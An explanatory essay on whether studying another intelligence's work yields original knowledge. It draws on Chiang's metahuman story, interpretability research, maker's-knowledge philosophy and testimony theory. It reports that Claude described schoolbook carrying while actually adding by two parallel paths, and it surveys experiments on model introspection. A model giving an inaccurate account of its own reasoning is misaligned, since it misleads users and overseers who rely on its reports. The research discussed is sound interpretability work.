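# Studying and reconstructing the work of another intelligence: is it knowledge, and is it original?

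## What is in dispute when people study the work of another intelligence?

People who study the work of another intelligence take a finished thing, such as a machine-written proof, a device from a lost civilisation or a trained neural network, and try to learn how it works or how its maker arrived at it. They disagree about whether what they learn this way ranks with what someone finds by studying the world directly. The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang set out this disagreement clearly in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story published in *Nature* on 1 June 2000 and later reprinted as "The Evolution of Human Science".

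The story has no characters and hardly any plot. Herche and Kern (2025), in *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, describe it as an editorial in a science journal of the distant future. The narrator notes that nobody has submitted original research for 25 years. A gene therapy that works only before an embryo's brain begins to form has produced "metahumans", who are far more intelligent than ordinary people. Metahumans share their findings by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary brains cannot receive. The human journals print translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant human readers. Some human scientists have left the field, and the others have turned to what the narrator calls hermeneutics, an old word for the interpretation of texts.

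Human scientists study metahuman work in three ways. Some decipher metahuman publications, and recent experiments have confirmed one decipherment of ten-year-old papers on the genetics of tissue compatibility. Others take metahuman appliances apart to learn the physical principles behind them, not to build rival products. The most speculative group observes metahuman research sites from a distance, including a particle collider under the Gobi Desert, using a portable neutrino detector that is itself a metahuman product no human understands.

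Critics in the story call all this a waste of time, like research into bronze smelting when steel tools are easy to get. The narrator replies that hermeneutics is a legitimate method of inquiry and "increases the body of human knowledge just as original research did". The narrator adds that human researchers may notice applications that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would let adults upgrade their minds gradually, and that the people who invented the technology behind the metahumans were no smarter than the journal's readers. But the first point is about usefulness and the second is closer to encouragement than to argument, so the story offers no real defence of the claim about knowledge. The claim is also slightly ambiguous. "Human knowledge" could mean whatever humans know, which a successful decipherment plainly adds to, or it could mean humanity's contribution to what anyone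 knows, which a decipherment may not add to at all.

"Hermeneutics" has a long history in the study of scripture and law, so plainer terms are useful here. An artefact, in this report, is anything that a mind or a trained system has produced. Original inquiry means finding something out by studying the world or a problem directly, without access to another mind's solution. Reconstruction means studying a finished artefact to work out how it works, why it works or how its maker arrived at it. Reverse engineering means reconstructing a mechanism by taking it apart, measuring it and changing its parts.

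### Three kinds of artefact

Texts and proofs are the most familiar kind of work to study. A student can check every line of a worked solution at the back of a school algebra book and still not see why the author divided by *x* at a particular step. The machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* (Ball, 2026) describes its 17 million lines of code as essentially unreadable by humans.

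A device such as a mechanical clock contains no statements to check. Someone who wants to understand it can open the case, follow the gears, and stop one wheel to see which others stop.

The internals of a neural network are its weights and intermediate computations, as opposed to the answers it gives. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports what the company's researchers found inside their own model, Claude, when it added 36 and 59. One path of computation approximates the sum while a parallel path determines its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When a user asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so the researchers could not have learned how it did the sum just by asking it.

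These kinds of artefact help an interpreter in different ways. An author usually writes a text for somebody to read. A clockmaker builds a clock to keep time, but works from a plan that another clockmaker could recognise. Nobody planned the two paths inside Claude. But people who have a copy of the network they study have far better access than Chiang's observers in the Gobi, because they can read every number in it, change any of them and run it again.

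Even with such complete access, the workings remain obscure because of how engineers make these systems. A neural network is a very long calculation. It takes in numbers, which in a chatbot stand for pieces of text, and passes them through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. During training, a program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one and adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the error, then repeats this with an enormous number of other examples. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next word. Engineers write the rule for adjusting the weights, but not the steps by which the finished network adds or translates. Those steps exist only as a pattern across billions of weights, which OpenAI's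 *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". A developer can print out any weight, but it is a number with no label saying what it is for, and its effect depends on thousands of others.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the algorithms a network has learned. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) identifies their underlying belief that trained networks have a mechanistic description that people can understand and that careful work can uncover. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards correct output whether or not anyone can understand how the network produces it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers should examine such assumptions about explanation as closely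 as they examine the models.

OpenAI's researchers have produced a small example of a finished reconstruction. In the Python programming language, a piece of text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same type. The researchers trained small language models with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then cut one model down to the smallest part that could still choose the right closing mark. In that part, two early neurons detect the opening mark and its type. A later operation copies the type from the opening mark to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. This part could do the task with the rest of the model removed, and the full model failed when the researchers deleted the part's few connections. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and large parts of them remain unexplained.

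Researchers disagree about how opaque large neural networks are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, stated in February that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood". In October Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers had misread the evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled, and that they can now understand most individual neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. A companion paper from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, found that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little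 more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since someone could label nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain how the neurons jointly produce an answer. Either way, developers release these systems well before anyone can fully explain how they work.

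### Four questions about any reconstruction

People who argue about the value of such work often mix up four questions: whether the result is true and justified, whether it brings understanding, whether it is new, and whether it was worth the effort. The finding about 36 plus 59 is a convenient example to apply them to.

Truth and justification depend on the evidence that Claude uses two parallel paths. Anthropic concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what the method shows may come from the tools rather than the model. This is an ordinary scientific worry about instruments, and it would apply equally to something nobody had built.

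Here, understanding why something is true means grasping the reasons well enough to explain them and apply them to new cases. A person who reads in a newspaper that chatbots add by two routes at once now believes something true, but may have no idea what errors to expect if one of the routes broke. Mario Krenn, a Tübingen researcher who works on AI as a tool for physics, expects that computers will soon produce solutions that physicists cannot follow, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He calls that prospect the "dystopia of future science", although he also thinks that new tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage. Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao voiced a similar fear at the 2026 International Congress of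 Mathematicians, that there will be a major result no human can explain.

Something can be new to one person, to humanity or to everyone. People have long known that 36 plus 59 is 95, but the method Claude uses to add them was new to the people who built Claude. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer imagine that aliens land who already know everything human scientists hope to discover. They expect that people would still have plenty to do, because communication would be hard, learning what the aliens know might take generations, and some of the aliens' knowledge might not overlap with ours at all. What people learned this way would be new to humanity but not to the aliens. Whether it counts as discovery depends on whether a discovery has to be new to everyone or only to humanity, and evidence about the aliens can't settle that.

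People also dispute whether this work is worth doing. Kempes and Krakauer separate the usefulness of science from the pursuit of understanding, and point out that more people play chess now than ever, long after machines became unbeatable at it. A car covers the marathon distance about ten times faster than the best runner, but people don't think less of the runner for it. These comparisons show that an activity can still be worth doing after machines surpass people at it. They give weaker support to Chiang's narrator, because a marathon runner isn't trying to add to anyone's knowledge, and someone could enjoy interpreting metahuman papers for a lifetime without adding to it either. The mathematicians at the congress also disagreed about the value of such work. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, told Scientific American that AI might solve the problems and leave people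 the joy of making sense of the answers. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology doubted whether the next generation would want that job.

### The derivative objection

The critics in Chiang's story offer a comparison but no argument. We can reconstruct a supporting argument in four steps, in our own words rather than any critic's, and call it "the derivative objection."

1. The maker already knows what the interpreter finds.
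2. The interpreter gets it from the maker, so it is second-hand.
3. Second-hand knowledge is inferior to discovery.
4. So the interpreter's work is worth less than original inquiry.

Any of the claims behind the conclusion could be false even if the others are true. The maker may not know how the work functions. Anthropic's engineers, for example, made the network that adds by two paths, but had to investigate it to find that out. Or the maker may know and tell nobody. Someone who opens a clock, stops its wheels one at a time and works out how the escapement releases the gears ends up knowing what the clockmaker knew, but her evidence comes from her own tests rather than from anyone's word. A critic could answer that she still got the clockmaker's knowledge, through the clock. One could also grant that the knowledge is second-hand but deny that this makes it worse, since every working scientist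 relies on results that other people established. The conclusion also assumes that the worth of a piece of work follows from the rank of the knowledge it yields. A person who takes apart a medical device to find out why it harms patients would have reason to reject that assumption.

The objection needs both of its first two claims. Suppose a metahuman had solved the structure of a protein years ago, and a human chemist who had never seen the solution worked it out from crystals in the laboratory. By any ordinary standard, that is original inquiry. The chemist can't claim priority, but the chemist's knowledge isn't borrowed. So the critic must show not only that someone already knew the answer, but also that it passed from the metahuman to the human, most obviously through an artefact.

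Refuting one of the claims would defeat this argument, but reconstruction could still rank below original inquiry for other reasons, such as interpreters making mistakes more often. The answer may also vary from case to case. The objection looks strongest for a clear text whose author understood every line, and weakest for internal workings that nobody planned.

The simplest reply is that natural scientists also interpret things they did not make. Biologists did not design the cell, and nobody calls cell biology derivative. Interpretability researchers often compare their own work to natural science. Anthropic takes neuroscience as its model and writes of "AI biology", and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) draws a parallel between mechanistic interpretability and the way scientists study physical systems.

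*Science as Hermeneutics*, a 4gravitons blog post responding to Chiang's story, makes the same case from a theoretical physicist's experience. The blogger calculates scattering amplitudes, which are formulas for the probabilities that subatomic particles collide in different ways. Feynman diagrams, the standard method, give the right formulas but take a lot of work. So researchers do some calculations the slow way, look for patterns in the resulting formulas, and treat each pattern as a hint of a principle that would allow a shortcut. They can sometimes prove that a pattern must hold, but at other times they only see it recur and assume that it will continue. The blogger says the diagrams already "know" every pattern, but in a form that nobody can use.

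The comparison fails where "know" appears in quotation marks, because a diagram cannot know anything. The patterns follow from the diagram much as theorems follow from axioms, and until a physicist noticed them, nobody knew them or could have explained them. The same is true of the cell. The objection's opening claim, that the maker already knows, therefore doesn't apply in natural science, but it does apply to Chiang's metahumans, who understand their own papers perfectly well. The reply does establish that inferring how a thing works from the finished thing is a respectable way to gain knowledge. A critic can accept that and still consider it second best when somebody already has the answer.

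Neural networks fall between the two cases. A network runs on steps that nobody wrote down in advance, as a cell does, but engineers built it for a purpose, as they would a clock, and chose how to train it. A language model also learns from text that people wrote, so some of what an interpreter finds inside may already be human knowledge. For a given network, the comparison with natural science is only as strong as the claim that nobody already knew what the interpreter found there.

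## Does whoever made a thing already know how it works?

The derivative objection assumes that the maker already knows what the interpreter finds. Several philosophers have gone further and held that people fully understand only what they make. Historians call this the maker's knowledge tradition, after the knowledge that someone supposedly has of a thing because they made it.

### Why making might bring knowledge

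In 1656 the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes used the idea that makers know what they make to explain why geometers can prove their results and physicists can't. Luciano Floridi quotes the passage in *A Defence of Constructionism*. Hobbes held that a science of anything depends on knowing beforehand what causes it and how it comes to be. Geometers draw their own figures, so their proofs only work out the consequences of what they did. For example, someone who draws a circle by swinging a taut string around a peg doesn't have to measure it to know that every point is equally far from the peg. Hobbes thought political philosophy could be equally certain, "because we make the commonwealth ourselves". But people did not make natural bodies, so they have to work back from the effects, which shows only what the causes may be.

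The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico turned the idea into a general principle in 1710, in *On the Most Ancient Wisdom of the Italians*. He wrote that the true and the made are interchangeable. God made nature, so only God fully knows it, while people can be certain about mathematics because they make its objects out of their own definitions. Vico later extended the principle to history, on the grounds that people made civil society. He also used it against Descartes, who had treated the mind's awareness of itself as the most secure knowledge. Vico replied that the mind perceives itself but did not make itself, so it does not know how it perceives.

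For Hobbes and Vico, somebody who studies another mind's artefact is roughly like a physicist, working back from effects to causes that the maker knew from the start. This view supports the derivative objection well, but Floridi's modern defence of the tradition supports it less. He holds that someone knows a thing when they can build, reproduce or model it and can fit what they learn into a correct account of why it is so. He counts taking a thing apart as well as putting it together, if done for the right reasons. His definition doesn't limit knowledge to the first person to make the thing. A person who dismantles a clock, works out what each wheel does and builds a second clock that keeps time would seem to know clocks in Floridi's sense.

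Floridi (2016), in *What a maker's knowledge could be*, looks more closely at what making a thing adds to knowledge of it. Alice puts two spoons of sugar in Bob's coffee. She knows that the coffee is sweet without tasting it, but Bob has to taste it or ask her. Floridi argues that they end up with the same information and differ only in how they can account for it. Alice's account is that she put the sugar in herself. The example is favourable to Alice because she fully controls a simple system and succeeds in what she meant to do. If somebody had filled the sugar bowl with salt, she would wrongly believe that the coffee was sweet, and Bob would discover the mistake when he tasted it.

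Alice knows that there is sugar in the cup, but making the coffee did not teach her why sugar dissolves or tastes sweet. A chemist could discover both by studying the cup, without learning anything from her. The derivative objection depends on the maker knowing whatever the interpreter finds, but Floridi's analysis supports only the claim that makers know what they deliberately brought about.

### Users, mechanics and steam engines

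Plato ranked makers below users. In Book X of the *Republic*, a flute-maker relies on a flute player to tell him which flutes play well, so Plato credits the player with knowledge and the maker with only correct belief. Likewise, a rider understands a horse's bit and reins, while the smith and the cobbler who make them do not. Floridi thinks this is badly wrong, and invites anyone who agrees with Plato to test the idea when their car breaks down. But this example doesn't quite help the maker, because most drivers would take the car to a mechanic, who didn't design it, may never have driven one, and learned the trade largely by working on finished cars.

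Plato and Floridi may also be answering different questions. A player can judge whether a flute is good, and a maker can say where to drill the holes. Neither skill includes knowing why a column of air of a certain length sounds a certain note. Plato came close to making this distinction in another dialogue, the *Euthydemus*, where he says that people need knowledge that combines making a thing with using it. Floridi complains that Plato drops the idea almost at once.

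The steam engine shows that people can build and improve a machine without fully understanding how it works. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, had an engine pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712. In the 1760s James Watt studied a small model of Newcomen's engine, measured how much steam it used and realised that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder, which the engine cooled at every stroke. He added a separate chamber for the cooling, and his engines burned far less coal. But neither man could have said how much work an engine could possibly get from a given amount of heat. Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, argued in 1824 that the limit depends on the temperatures between which the engine runs. He still assumed that heat was a fluid that the engine did not use up, an error that Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson corrected around 1850, well over a century after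 Newcomen's engine.

The maker of a thing can know the answer to one question about it and not to another. Newcomen knew that steam filled the cylinder of his engine, that a jet of cold water condensed it, and that the weight of the atmosphere then pushed the piston down. Someone who dug up a Newcomen engine and worked this out would learn only what Newcomen knew. But Carnot also studied machines that other people had built, and he found something that none of their makers had known.

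### Who makes a neural network?

Newcomen at least knew what each part of his engine was for. It is hard to find anyone or anything that knows even that about a neural network. The candidates are the engineers, the training process and the network itself.

Researchers often say that neural networks are grown, not built. A builder decides what each part will do before putting it in place. A gardener can choose the seed, feed the soil, tie the plant to a trellis and raise excellent tomatoes without knowing how a leaf turns light into sugar. Similarly, engineers set up the training, and the network develops ways of solving problems as it trains. Anthropic writes that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

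The company's own researchers guessed wrong about how their model writes rhyming verse. They expected to show that Claude writes word by word and picks a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line. Instead they found that it had candidate rhymes ready before it started the line. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it chose "rabbit" and wrote towards it. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern for "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Making Claude gave them little authority on how it works, since they needed experiments to find this out.

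The slogan slightly understates what the engineers know. They designed every basic operation in the network, they can record each step of training, and they could train another like it. By Hobbes's standard they seem very well placed, since they know in complete detail how the network came about. But in his example of geometry, the way somebody makes a figure also explains its properties, usually within a line or two. The recipe for a network determines all of its weights just as strictly, but nobody can deduce from the recipe what the weights do, so knowing how the network came about is very different from knowing how it works. Floridi's definition fits this case better. The engineers can build and rebuild the network, but they can't give the correct account for most questions about its workings.

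The training process is a better candidate for the maker of the internals, since it set the weights. But it is only a procedure, and it keeps no record of why a given change helped. A critic who says the process "knows" in some extended sense would also have to say that natural selection knows how the cell works and that biology is therefore derivative, which the critic presumably doesn't believe.

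### What Claude does with 36 + 59

The network itself is the most interesting candidate for already knowing how it works, because it contains the mechanism and can also answer questions. Claude's addition of 36 and 59 is a good test, since the researchers could compare the two parallel paths it used with the explanation it gave.

The researchers traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, meaning patterns of activity that they had matched to some recognisable property of the input or the answer. On the approximate path, a feature for adding a number near 57 led to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which favoured answers near 92. On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature that works like one entry in a memorised addition table. This favoured answers ending in 5, of which 95 is the nearest to 92.

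The same table entry also appeared in text without sums. In one example, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what they think it does, at least in this case.

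The researchers also traced the sum in the conversation where Claude said it had carried the 1. They found the same features active as before, so Claude had not used the schoolbook method it described. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. Its explanation of a sum therefore need not match how it did the sum.

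*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) generalizes the point. A model explains its answer by running a further computation after giving it, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever produced the answer. It may construct a plausible story instead. Reading more of the model's explanations doesn't settle the matter, because something could influence the answer without the model naming it.

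*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a long line of psychological research in which people, too, confidently give false explanations of their own behaviour. This fits Vico's view, since neither a person nor a network made the machinery it thinks with. Still, one wrong answer about arithmetic doesn't show that a network has no access to its own states.

### Can a network detect its own states?

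Researchers can't test this just by talking to a model, because it was trained on a lot of human writing about inner life and can imitate it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by inserting states whose content he already knew. To get a pattern that represented a word such as "dust", he recorded a Claude model's internal activity in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, asked whether it noticed one, and on some trials added the pattern while it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly.

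Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, but Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of trials, even at the most favourable strength and place of injection. The standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain its successes. In one failed trial with the word "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

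Lindsey also tested whether models can tell what they intended to write. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as its own. Its answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the visible text, which is some evidence that it has real access to that state. But the model was wrong to claim it had intended the word, since Lindsey had put it there.

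Detecting an injection is easier for a model than identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download. At the best injection point, Alibaba's Qwen model detected an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers, but it never named the right concept more than 13.9% of the time at any point. The corresponding figures for Meta's Llama were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model raised a false alarm, although there were few trials without an injection, 30 for one model and 50 for the other. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" about three-quarters of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. If a model had even partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should at least be related to the right answer.

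Lederman and Mahowald's controls also give some reason for caution. At one setting, Qwen under injection answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. They still think the effect is real because, at the settings they rely on, the model reported an injection into itself more often than it answered yes to any of these control questions.

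The rates also depend heavily on how developers train a model and how researchers question it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. The finished assistant raised no false alarms, but it detected only 10.8% of fairly weak injections. The researchers suspected that assistants learn to deny having thoughts, so they disabled the part of the model's activity that drives refusals. Detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar increase without altering the model. They gave a smaller Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, and its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by 0.6%. So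 models may register more than they report, and a low score in one experiment doesn't set an upper limit on what they can detect.

In these experiments the model answers in its own words, and in most of them another AI model grades the answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided this by injecting a concept at one of ten numbered places in a fixed text and asking the model for the number, or for "none". Three small models gave the right place in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. But they also named a place in 11% to 37% of trials with no injection, and for one model that figure reached 87% when the researchers shuffled the digits that labelled the places. The success rates are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier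 trials.

Singh and colleagues doubt that any of this is introspection. In Lindsey's design, "someone has tampered with my internals" and "something here is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. So they added trials in which they left the model's internals alone but wrote in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed Lindsey's test often reported these trials as injections too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish this from an injection. Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models had to predict labels computed from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input words predicted the labels just as well, so the models may not have been introspecting.

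Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an odd internal state can count as introspection, if the report really depends on that state and isn't just the state put directly into words. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. We can rely on a smoke alarm to detect smoke, but we wouldn't say it understands fire. The weaker meaning is enough for the question of what makers know, but even that kind of introspection has gaps. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that researchers could read from its activity at the point where it formed its answer. However the researchers asked, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access to internal states mixed, which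 seems about right.

Even a model that passed all these tests perfectly could say that "bread" was active, and perhaps where, without being able to say that it adds by two routes. Similarly, a person can always know when they are hungry without knowing how digestion works. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude can describe the contents of one set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, which emerged in training without anyone designing it. This may explain why some self-reports are accurate, but a list of active words still doesn't explain the model's method.

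### Where the premise holds

The claim that the maker already knows is mostly false for the internals of neural networks. The engineers have to investigate, the training process doesn't know anything, and the network's reports of its states are unreliable. In the addition case, its report of its method is false. Better training might make such reports more reliable. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* trained a model to name its pain state without error, but the state had to be identified first. Anyone who wanted to rely on a network's account of its own workings would first have to check many such accounts against the workings themselves, which is the work that the objection calls derivative.

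A model that writes a short proof can reread the steps and answer questions about them, as another reader might. But it may know as little about how it found the proof as it does about how it adds numbers.

A designer who understands the design, such as a clockmaker, does already know what the parts do, though not necessarily why brass expands in summer. The claim that makers know how their work functions holds best for Chiang's metahumans, who wrote their papers and designed their appliances on purpose. They might describe inaccurately how they arrived at a discovery, as people often do, but human readers who decipher the genetics in a metahuman paper are finding out something its authors already knew.

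## Is knowledge taken from another mind's work second-hand?

Even if a maker knows everything that an interpreter will find, as Chiang's metahumans do, the derivative objection succeeds only if the interpreter's knowledge comes from the maker and is second-hand for that reason. The English philosopher John Locke made the classic complaint about second-hand knowledge in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He wrote that having other people's opinions floating in our brains "makes us not one jot the more knowing, though they happen to be true". He compared borrowed opinions to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves and dust when the recipient tries to use it.

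Locke was attacking teachers who told their pupils to accept certain principles as inborn and never question them. If his complaint applied to all knowledge, people would know very little. Nobody remembers being born, so people know their birthdays only through testimony (being told something and trusting the teller). The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that we can't check how reliable testimony is without using more of it, since the maps, records and textbooks we would consult are mostly testimony too.

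Scientists depend on second-hand knowledge as much as anyone. In 1985 the American philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, each of whom had to take some of its contents on trust. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, reports that philosophers who study scientific collaboration now largely accept that modern research is impossible without such trust.

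But a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a physicist who believes a theorem because a well-regarded mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. This belief is reasonable only if somebody has good evidence for the theorem, in this case the proof itself. Hardwig made the same point about chains of appeals to authority. So a critic can drop Locke's claim that second-hand knowledge isn't knowledge and still say that it depends on somebody else's first-hand work.

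### Knowing that and understanding why

Locke's comparison to fairy money fits understanding better than knowledge. In one example, a house burns down because of faulty wiring. A fire officer tells the owner the cause, and she tells her young son. The boy now knows that the wiring caused the fire, but he has no idea how wiring could start one. Duncan Pritchard, who devised a version of this case, concludes that the boy doesn't understand why the house burned down.

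The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills describes what someone like the boy lacks. On her account, a person needs six abilities to understand that *q* is the reason why *p*. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of why *p* and explain it in their own words. They can conclude that *p* from *q*, work back from *p* to *q*, and make both inferences in similar new cases. The boy can repeat his mother's sentence, but he wouldn't worry about a frayed cable in his grandmother's kitchen.

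Hills argues that being told something doesn't supply these abilities, even when the teller includes the reason. The listener gains a fact but needs a skill to use it in new cases, and people don't usually acquire skills, such as playing the piano, by believing what they hear. Hills is mainly interested in morality. In one of her examples, a woman called Eleanor wonders whether eating meat is wrong, asks a trustworthy friend and simply accepts the answer. Eleanor may well know that it is wrong, but she couldn't defend the view or say what it implies about leather shoes. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) discusses this limitation as one of several explanations of why relying on other people's moral judgement seems odd but relying on their directions to the station doesn't.

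Other philosophers think testimony can do more. Jones and Schroeter (2014) hold that people can learn moral reasons from testimony and then act for those reasons. Hills accepts that testimony can pass on knowledge of the reasons, but holds that people with only this knowledge cannot act for them because they lack understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that the problem is deference, where the listener simply accepts a verdict. A listener who asks questions and gets answers adapted to what she has not yet grasped may come to understand through the conversation.

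The house fire example gives this side some support. The officer's one sentence gave the owner an understanding of the fire, because she already knew what electricity can do. Hills could reply that the owner already had the ability and the officer supplied only a fact. Both sides agree that the listener must contribute a good deal herself, so the remaining dispute is largely about who deserves the credit.

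This is a problem for the derivative objection. If Hills is right, a human can't come to understand a metahuman paper simply by believing its authors. If her opponents are right, the authors could pass on their understanding, but most easily by patiently answering questions. Chiang's human readers have only baffling translations, so they would have to work out most of it themselves.

### A teacher who doesn't believe her own lesson

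The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that a listener can gain knowledge from a speaker who doesn't have it. She compares the usual picture of testimony to a line of people passing buckets of water, in which nobody can hand on a full bucket without having one. In *Learning from Words* (2008) she describes a schoolteacher, Stella, whose religious faith leads her to reject the theory of evolution. Stella still considers it her duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Stella doesn't know this, because she doesn't believe it, but her pupils seem to know it as well as the pupils of any other careful teacher.

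One reply is that biologists already knew it and Stella merely relayed it. Peter Graham, another American philosopher, changed the story to meet this reply. In his version, the teacher also rejects evolution, but finds a fossil on a school trip that proves something nobody knew about the area's past. She tells the class what it proves without believing it. If the pupils now know it, they are the first people who do. But the teachers in both stories understand the evidence and refuse to accept it, which is very different from having no beliefs at all.

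On Lackey's view, the pupils learn from Stella's words. Her statements must be reliable and the pupils must have reason to accept them, but what she privately thinks doesn't matter. Neural networks may know nothing. If so, and if only a speaker who knows could give knowledge, nobody could gain knowledge by trusting a network's answer, however often its answers were right. Lackey rejects that requirement, but she doesn't extend her argument to neural networks. Freiman (2024) points out in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that Lackey holds that testimonial beliefs come only from persons, who have intentions, desires and goals. *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* examines whether AI systems can produce knowledge or understanding in their users if they have none themselves.

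If they can, "second-hand" is a misleading description even of someone who trusts an AI system completely, because she has learned something that nobody knew before her. Critics could still fairly say that she deserves little credit for it.

### Three ways to learn that 8,051 = 83 × 97

However, interpreters rarely just believe what they find. They can trust what an artefact states, check its reasoning, or take it apart. A simple arithmetic example shows how much each approach depends on the maker.

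Around 1960 the American mathematician Carl Pomerance, then at school, had five minutes in a contest to write 8,051 as a product of smaller numbers. He could have tried possible divisors one by one, but he guessed that whoever set the problem had a clever method in mind, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, and ran out of time.

Suppose that a friend or a chatbot now tells a student that the answer is 83 × 97. If she believes it without checking, her belief rests entirely on the source. If the source had said 87 × 93, she would have believed that just as firmly and been wrong, because 87 × 93 is 8,091.

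The student can check that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying. A hundred 83s make 8,300, and taking away three of them, or 249, leaves 8,051. Once she has done this, it doesn't matter whether the source was honest, or even whether it understood multiplication. She still relies on her memory and on the times tables somebody taught her, as she would in any calculation. Checking is also much less work than searching, because she needs only one multiplication, while someone who tried dividing by the prime numbers in order would reach 83 on the twenty-third division. But she doesn't learn from the multiplication how anyone could have found the factors.

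To get further, she can take the answer apart. The numbers 83 and 97 are each 7 away from 90, so their product is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). When she multiplies this out, the two middle terms, +90 × 7 and −7 × 90, cancel and leave 90² − 7², or 8,100 − 49. So 8,051 is a square number with a smaller square taken away, and any number of that form splits in the same way:

*a*² − *b*² = (*a* − *b*) × (*a* + *b*)

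If somebody now asks her to factor 2,021, she can notice that it is 45² − 2² and answer 43 × 47. She can also say when the method will be slow. Any product of two odd numbers is a difference of two squares, but when the factors are far apart she may have to try many squares before she finds the right pair. By Hills's tests she understands why 8,051 factors as it does, and nobody told her about the squares. She still can't be sure that the person who set the problem was thinking of squares, since that person may have just multiplied two primes.

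Her final belief doesn't rest on trust in the source. If she later learned that the source had been guessing, she would have no reason to change her mind, whereas someone who had taken the answer on trust would. But she started with the answer, and might never have found the squares without it. So "second-hand" can mean either that someone's reasons for a belief depend on another person's word, or that another person's work led them to it. A student who works through Euclid's proofs holds her geometry second-hand only in the sense that Euclid led her to it, and few people would say she knows less geometry because of that. Locke wouldn't have said so either, since he measured knowledge by how much of a truth we ourselves consider and comprehend.

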